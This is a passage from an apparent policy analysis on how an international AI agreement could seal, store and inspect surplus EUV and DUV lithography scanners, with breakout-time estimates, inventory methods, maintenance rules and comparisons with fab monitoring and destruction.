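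A threshold would also go out of date. Patel argues that an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, is worth more today than it was three years ago, partly because newer models get better results from the same hardware. If that continues, a threshold that seemed safe when governments signed an agreement could be too high a few years later.

*How to Catch a GPU* looks at how a state might acquire chips outside an AI agreement, for example by diverting them during transport. This becomes easier when fewer chips are needed, but the study finds no particular cluster size at which control fails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) focuses more on the capacity to make chips, because a production line can supply them for many years. It singles out the danger that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then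 withdraw.

An agreement could still state a breakout time for chips, but only after the parties had chosen a number:

Time to N accelerators = time to the first one + N / (scanners × accelerators per scanner per day)

For an EUV scanner left in place, the middle estimate is about 29 weeks to the first accelerator. The totals below assume 1,200 accelerators a day per scanner.

| Accelerators | Weeks with one scanner | Weeks with ten scanners |
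|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 41 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 148 | 41 |

With ten scanners, an owner would wait 29 weeks for its first accelerator and only about one more week for 100,000. Sealing more of the surplus would delay a million accelerators a great deal but would barely delay a small batch, because restarting the machines and making the chips accounts for nearly all of the wait for a small batch.

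A reinstalled centrifuge cascade produces a little enriched uranium soon after it starts, and the state then needs months to collect enough for a bomb. That uranium remains a danger even if the state stops early, whereas half-made wafers are useless until a fab finishes them. With a scanner, other governments would therefore have most of their time to respond before the first new chip existed, provided they learned promptly that the owner had broken the seal.

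## How a seal on surplus scanners could be arranged

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the production of AI chips, and some have suggested closing chip plants in ways that other states could verify. None of these proposals appears to cover what would happen to scanners left idle by a limit. An agreement to store them would first have to define which scanners are surplus, because the machines that print AI chips also print chips for phones and cars.

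### What has been proposed

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until they can make it safe. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and a technical body would organise inspections. Under Article VI, this body would monitor AI chips from the first wafer to final assembly, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

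The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop states from building up spare capacity for a breakout (a dash for superintelligence before anyone can intervene). The limit would apply to chips, so a chipmaker could obey it and still own many idle scanners. Selling chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, and inspectors would oversee the closure or conversion of a fab. But nothing in Article VI covers an unused scanner that stays with its owner.

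The draft is stricter about surplus AI chips, which it would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. The same rule would make sense for scanners, since an owner can break a seal.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready various controls are for use. They see no technical obstacle to shutting down a fab verifiably, because other states could check satellite images and electricity use. They expect inspecting working fabs, or controlling equipment such as EUV scanners, to take significant further effort. They also outline a moratorium on all new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify for themselves because only a few dozen advanced fabs make such chips. The plan does not cover what owners may do with the scanners left in closed fabs.

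*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the policies in eight proposals into categories. Two of the proposals include caps on chip production, and three include fab inspections. No category covers storing chipmaking machines, although the study recommends tracking them. Any design for sealed storage therefore has to be inferred from these proposals, the Iranian case and the way scanners work.

### Which scanners are surplus

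Counting surplus centrifuges was simple, because the Iran deal set the number that could run and they all enriched uranium. Inspectors can't sort scanners into those for AI chips and those for phones. They can distinguish the finished products, since AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, as the notes to Article VI point out. The parties would therefore have to calculate the surplus from permitted output:

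Surplus scanners = scanners owned − (exposures needed a year for permitted chips / exposures per scanner a year) − an agreed margin for breakdowns

Suppose a chipmaker owns 50 EUV scanners and needs 20 of them for AI chips and 30 for everything else. A cap that cuts its AI output by three-quarters would reduce its needs to 35 scanners, leaving 15 surplus before any margin. If the company then forecasts that demand for its other chips will grow by half, it needs all 50 and has no surplus. Every chipmaker would therefore have a reason to forecast high demand. Negotiators could base the calculation on average output over the previous few years instead of on forecasts, and review it annually.

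The worldwide surplus might be small. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips accounted for about 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025. If they used a similar share of EUV capacity, ending their production would free about 33 of the roughly 275 EUV scanners in use. The other 242 would keep making ordinary chips, and their owners could switch them to AI chips without opening a seal. The surplus would probably be larger under a later cap. If AI chips used half of all EUV exposures and a cap cut their output by 80 per cent, 40 per cent of the scanners would be surplus.

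The arrangement would differ seriously from Iran's, where every running centrifuge already counted against the limit. Sealing surplus scanners would reduce the number of AI chips a state could make in a breakout, but inspectors would still need to watch the fabs that stayed open.

The equipment for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would be easier to classify. AI chips use over 90 per cent of the output of both, so a deep cut in AI chips would leave most of that equipment idle whatever happened to phone sales. Sealing it along with the scanners would also make it harder to switch a phone-chip line to accelerators. But more companies make this equipment than make EUV scanners, so an owner could probably replace it sooner.

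The parties would also have to decide which models to include. EUV and immersion DUV scanners print the critical layers of AI chips. Older machines can print some of the rest, but sealing them would disrupt ordinary production and greatly increase the number of machines to inspect. ASML says about 1,800 scanners from its 1990s PAS 5500 family are still in use. An agreement could reasonably leave these out.

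### Building the inventory

Inspectors would first need a list of every relevant scanner, with its serial number and location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a similar register for large clusters of AI chips, which states would have to submit within 120 days and update at least every 90 days. Scanners should be much easier to list, because there are only a few hundred EUV machines, compared with about 20 million frontier AI chips (an Epoch AI figure cited in *How to Catch a GPU*).

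Inspectors could compare three sets of records:

- **Manufacturers' records** show what ASML and Nikon shipped and to whom, but may miss later sales between chipmakers.
- **Service records** show where a machine was at an engineer's last visit, but miss machines that other companies maintain.
- **Customs records** show machines crossing a border, but miss those that a country makes for itself or moves internally.

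Every machine on these lists should then appear somewhere in the inventory:

Scanners made = scanners running + scanners sealed + scanners awaiting installation or repair + scanners confirmed destroyed

A missing machine would require an explanation. If two lists of scanners were compiled independently, inspectors could also estimate how many machines were on neither. Suppose service records show 300 scanners in a country, customs records show 280, and 270 appear in both. The standard estimate of the total is 300 × 280 / 270, or about 311. The two lists together contain 310, so about one machine is probably missing from both. This method fails when a state hides machines on purpose, because it would try to keep them off both lists.

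The inventory would be most reliable for EUV scanners, which have one manufacturer and need its engineers, and least reliable for immersion scanners in China. Chinese fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical parts and sensors from independent suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. ASML's records therefore may not show what is inside a machine or whether it still works, and public estimates of the Chinese fleet are too rough to resolve this uncertainty.

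Inspectors could also talk to the people who work on the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective ways to check claims about chip production. A scanner would stay hidden only if the engineers who installed it, the operators who ran it and the suppliers of its parts all kept quiet.

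### In the fab, in a warehouse or abroad

Leaving a surplus scanner where it stands would be the safest option for the machine and the easiest for its owner to reverse. Inspectors could seal the opening where wafers enter and seal the light source's power supply in the off position. The owner could then keep the optics clean and at a steady temperature but couldn't print anything. A meter on the electricity supply would give a separate check, since an EUV scanner's lasers use far more power than its temperature controls. But the scanner could be ready again within two to ten weeks.

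Storing the scanners in a national warehouse would add months to the time needed to restart them. Inspectors could guard many scanners in one building, and the owner would find it hard to remove such large machines unnoticed. However, moving the scanners would increase the risk of damage and require a lot of skilled labour. ASML refurbishes only about 30 systems in a typical year, most of them old DUV models. It installs many more new ones, so it has the staff to dismantle scanners, but moving a hundred would take staff away from its normal work.

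Storage in a third country, as Levite proposed for Iran's advanced centrifuges, would give other governments the most protection. The Netherlands would be the obvious host because ASML has engineers, parts and clean workshops there. But Chinese chipmakers would worry that the Dutch government might keep their machines under American pressure. The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial export rules were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). That might reassure China, but probably not enough for it to send the Netherlands equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

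Negotiators could agree to store scanners in different places. New machines that a cap had made unnecessary could stay in their delivery crates, which would avoid the risk of dismantling them, and they would take the longest to bring into use. Installed scanners could stay in place at first. The parties could require a move to a warehouse if an owner blocked an inspection or broke a seal without good reason, although by then the owner might refuse.

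### Sealing the machine or holding a part

Inspectors could make a scanner left in place harder to restart by storing an essential part elsewhere. Ideally, engineers could remove this part without disturbing the rest of the scanner, and the owner couldn't replace it. Few parts meet both conditions. Engineers regularly change the collector mirror and droplet generator of an EUV light source, so removing them should do little harm, but for the same reason a fab may have spares. The projection optics are almost irreplaceable, but removing them would risk the alignment that makes the scanner valuable.

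Removing and holding a scanner's wafer stage, as a compromise, might leave the machine misaligned. A pseudonymous Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times claims that removing the stage from an immersion scanner without factory calibration can ruin an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore. This is weak evidence, but an owner would want ASML's opinion before agreeing. Chinese fabs have also bought stages from independent suppliers, so holding one would offer less security for DUV than for EUV.

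For EUV scanners, inspectors could remove both the collector and the droplet generator, keep them under seal in another country, and count every spare. For DUV scanners, crating the whole machine would probably be more reliable than holding a part.

### Maintenance and replacement

Engineers would need to maintain sealed scanners, and a visit to preserve a machine can look much like one to prepare it for production. According to Tom's Hardware, export rules already let ASML provide basic maintenance for older machines in China but not upgrades that would improve their performance beyond narrow thresholds. An agreement could similarly list permitted tasks, such as changing filters, testing pumps and replacing coolant. An inspector would watch the engineers open the seal, would check their work against the list and would fit a new seal afterwards.

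Owners would also want proof that their machines still worked. Inspectors could allow a few test wafers a year and keep or destroy them afterwards. They could check the number of exposures against the scanner's internal records, though they would need ASML's help to read some of these. If a country had 100 sealed scanners, and two inspectors visited each one twice a year for three days, the visits would take 1,200 days of work a year, or about six full-time inspectors.

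States could enforce these rules through export licences. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment in June that calls for requiring a licence to service equipment at important chip plants. The amendment is meant to restrict rivals, but governments could also use such licences to allow servicing only if the seals are intact and an inspection has been completed.

The rules for replacing scanners would have to differ from those at Natanz, where Iran could take one IR-1 out of storage for each that had failed, because a newer scanner can do much more work than the one it replaces. By ASML's ratings, replacing the previous EUV model with an NXE:3800E would raise capacity by nearly 40 per cent. The agreement should therefore count exposures per year as well as machines.

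To control withdrawals of parts, inspectors could number the main modules and release one only in exchange for the broken module it would replace. The broken module would go into the sealed store so that the owner could not secretly repair it and build up a reserve. If a running scanner wore out, it would still count as a working machine until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

### Inspectors, costs and trade secrets

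The IAEA has experience with seals and cameras, but its mandate covers nuclear material, not chip plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the work to a new technical body and rely heavily on the United States and China to check each other. But Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, could hardly accept Chinese officials in TSMC's fabs. Inspectors from countries without advanced chipmakers might be more acceptable, with ASML's engineers as technical advisers. ASML should not have the final word, because it earns money from selling and servicing the machines.

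Compensation would probably cost far more than inspection. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the money tied up in a $200 million scanner costs about $10 million a year, before counting lost profits or the machine's falling value. For 100 scanners, that is about $1 billion a year, compared with the €9.2 million the IAEA needed for all its extra verification in Iran. According to the draft's commentary, the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it, and owners of sealed scanners would presumably demand similar terms.

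Governments could recover the money through a fee on permitted AI chips. If a cap allowed a million chips a year, a fee of $1,000 each would raise $1 billion. The fee would be about 3 per cent of the price of an Nvidia H100 in 2025. It would rise as the cap tightened, because the cost of more idle scanners would be spread over fewer chips.

Chipmakers would also fear for their trade secrets. A visitor to a working fab could learn which machines a company uses, in what order and how well they perform. An inspector in a warehouse would learn much less, since it would contain only scanners. If a scanner stayed in the fab, the owner could put screens around it and give inspectors a separate entrance, and cameras could point only at the seals.

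Arms control offers a precedent for checking a site from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain factories around the clock for up to 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it, but under the rules the draft describes, they could not enter the factory. Gate checks would also work for scanners, which are too big to be taken out unnoticed. Inspectors at the gate could not tell whether an owner had restarted a scanner inside the building, so they would still need electronic seals or meters there.

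### Could ASML switch the scanners off?

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML can shut down its EUV scanners remotely (Taipei Times, 2024). US officials had asked what would happen to TSMC's machines if China attacked Taiwan, and ASML had reassured the Dutch government. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and ASML declined to comment. The shutdown could work through the software updates that the scanners need during maintenance, according to The Next Web (2024).

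Remote disabling would be a useful supplement to seals because it could stop a machine even after inspectors lost access to it, as happened in Iran. But if the shutdown depends on updates, an owner could disconnect the scanner, refuse new software and keep using it until it needed service. The report also covered only EUV scanners, so it gives no reason to expect that ASML could stop the DUV machines China relies on.

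Chipmakers would have good reason to distrust a permanent switch. A hacker who gained control of it could stop much of the world's advanced chip production, and a government could threaten to use it in an unrelated trade dispute. A safer arrangement would require a code to restart a sealed scanner but would not affect scanners already in use. ASML would issue the code only if the parties to the agreement approved. The draft would similarly let its executive council disable AI chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use.

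Skilled engineers might eventually get a scanner running without its restart code by replacing the control software, especially if a state gave them several machines to practise on. Nobody outside ASML seems to know how long that would take, so governments should not count on the code for more than a short delay.

### Would inspectors know of every scanner?

Sealed storage would delay a breakout only if the inventory was complete, inspectors noticed a removal quickly, restarting the machines took longer than other governments needed to respond, and new scanners did not replace the sealed ones. Each assumption is open to a serious objection.

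A state could hide scanners before the inventory began, and it would not need many, since one EUV scanner could support the production of hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year.

With an audited register, inspectors could visit every EUV machine ASML had built, which would make it easier to settle disputes like the one over whether an EUV scanner had reached China. A hidden scanner could make chips only inside a fab, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that covert fabs will remain unable to make frontier AI chips for the next few years. The most likely hiding place is therefore a known fab, where inspectors could count the scanners.

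This answer is convincing for EUV but only partly so for immersion DUV. A few unlisted machines among several hundred would be hard to find, and engineers could assemble a working scanner from parts of others. An agreement could tolerate small errors in the DUV count if its cap allowed for them.

### Would they notice a removal in time?

A chipmaking state could end the monitoring of its stored scanners, as Iran did with its centrifuges. It might blame a security threat and deny that it had moved anything. Other governments might then spend months arguing about whether this was a violation.

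No seal can prevent that, but the agreement could define it in advance. If inspectors lost access for more than, say, a week, the other parties would treat all the seals as broken. Seals and cameras could also send their data abroad every day, so inspectors would still have the record up to the day the state cut the link. The rule on lost access would have to allow for real emergencies such as earthquakes. It would also have to cover attacks, because other states could complain, as Iran did, that their inspected sites had been bombed.

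A more difficult case is an owner that leaves its seals intact but switches its running scanners from making phone chips to making accelerators. Inspectors would find nothing wrong at the store, so they would have to detect the change from the chips leaving the fab, orders for masks and memory, or work at the packaging plants.

### Would restarting take longer than a response?

Other governments could use whatever time remained after detection:

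Time to spare = restart time − delay in detection − time to agree and carry out a response

For a scanner left in place, the first accelerators would take about 21 to 39 weeks after the seal was broken. Suppose inspectors need one week to report the break, and governments then need 150 days (about 21 weeks) to act together, the same period the MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with American ones. The governments' response would then come somewhere between one week too late and 17 weeks early. For a crated EUV scanner, which would take 39 to 77 weeks, it would come 17 to 55 weeks early.

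Even 150 days may be optimistic, since Congress had not passed the MATCH Act itself about seven months after it was introduced. If governments began negotiating only after someone broke a seal, the owner could have new chips before they agreed on anything.

The participating countries could respond to a breach much faster if they had agreed on the measures beforehand. ASML would stop sending parts, software and engineers to the scanners' owner as soon as the technical body confirmed a broken seal, and memory makers would stop their deliveries to that owner. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States would have to write these steps into their laws when they joined. A response in two or three weeks then seems feasible, and storing the scanners in place would leave at least four months before the first new chips were made.

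This would work well against a state that depends on imports and less well against China, which is developing its own equipment and memory. Cutting off service would also harm DUV scanners already in use only gradually, so the parties would have a stronger reason to insist that China's surplus scanners be crated.

### Would new scanners replace the sealed ones?

In Iran, new centrifuges eventually mattered far more than the stored ones. The same could happen with scanners, even without any Chinese progress. At its 2025 rate of 48 EUV systems a year, ASML would need about eight months to replace the 33 scanners that a complete halt to AI chips might have freed that year. Sealing old machines would achieve little unless the agreement also limited deliveries of new ones. The draft's executive council could do this by refusing to approve equipment sales, which either the United States or China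 could veto.

Limits on ASML would not bind Chinese toolmakers. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), based on a Reuters report of 28 July, names Shanghai Aishengna as the producer. This state-owned company has absorbed teams from earlier Chinese lithography firms and reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters' source expected the scanners to need further testing. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five, while other reports still expected deliveries later in the year.

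The Chinese scanner can reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Nobody has published its speed or accuracy. Many critical parts come from Japan, and supply delays have held back production. If Aishengna meets its plans, the 25 machines will add about 7 per cent to China's fleet of roughly 350 immersion scanners by the end of 2027, or less in capacity if they are slower than ASML's. At 20 a year, though, China could replace 100 sealed scanners in five years.

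China's EUV programme is further from production. A prototype in Shenzhen was generating EUV light by early 2025, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

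Also in October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. If a scanner's speed fell in proportion to the power of its source, one rated at 220 wafers an hour would process five or six. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, noted that China had announced a DUV scanner a few years ago and that there was still no word of its use in mass production.

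The experts' doubts are reasonable, since a light source is only one part of a scanner and this one has about a fortieth of the power needed. But more than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the Shenzhen programme, and the official target is much earlier than the experts' forecast. A ten-year agreement should account for the possibility that China builds its own EUV scanners before it ends.

It would be best to include Chinese machines in the register from the start. An owner could begin using a new scanner only after sealing or destroying one with the same yearly capacity. China could then keep developing its industry without raising its total output. Over time, though, its running scanners would increasingly be Chinese and its sealed ones Dutch, so a threat to withdraw ASML's parts and service would become much less effective.

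ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales to China only makes Chinese toolmakers work faster. CNAS replies that China decided to make its own equipment long ago and will pursue that aim whatever others do. A cap that applied to everyone might provoke China less than an export ban aimed at it alone, but China would still want to be independent of ASML. Of the four assumptions, this one will probably weaken most over time.

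### Compared with monitoring and destruction

The table compares storage with the main alternatives. The times show how long the owner would take to produce its first new accelerators, assuming it already has masks, memory and packaging.

| Measure | How an owner could evade it | Weeks to first new accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fabs that stay open | Switch running scanners from other chips | about 18–31 |
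| Sealing surplus scanners in place | Break the seals and restart | 21–39 |
| Crating surplus scanners | Break the seals and reassemble | 27–77 |
| Destroying surplus scanners | Buy or build new ones | Depends on supply; at least as long as crating |

Monitoring open fabs has to come first because it covers the fastest route to more AI chips and the largest number of machines. It is also the most intrusive measure. Inspectors would need regular information about what a fab makes, and a chipmaker could dispute every new design that was hard to classify as an AI chip or something else. Storage can't replace this monitoring, but it would leave an owner who deceived the inspectors in an open fab with fewer scanners for making AI chips.

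Closing whole fabs, as Barnett and colleagues suggest, would be simpler to verify, because any sign of production would be a violation. Closure would suit a complete moratorium better than a cap. Most advanced fabs also make ordinary chips, so closing them to stop AI chip production would hurt phone and computer makers too. A fab that made almost nothing but AI chips would be a good candidate for closure, and inspectors could seal its scanners in place.

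Destroying a surplus scanner would remove the risk of its owner restarting it. But EUV scanners cost $150 million to $400 million each, so destroying 33 of them would waste about $5 billion to $13 billion of equipment. Destruction would also be hard to reverse, and Barnett and colleagues want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured. If a state refused to join the agreement because it required destruction, none of that state's machines would be covered.

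Storage is therefore the better choice for modern scanners, as long as the parties also monitor open fabs and limit new deliveries. Destruction makes more sense for worn-out machines, which are worth little to their owners except for parts.
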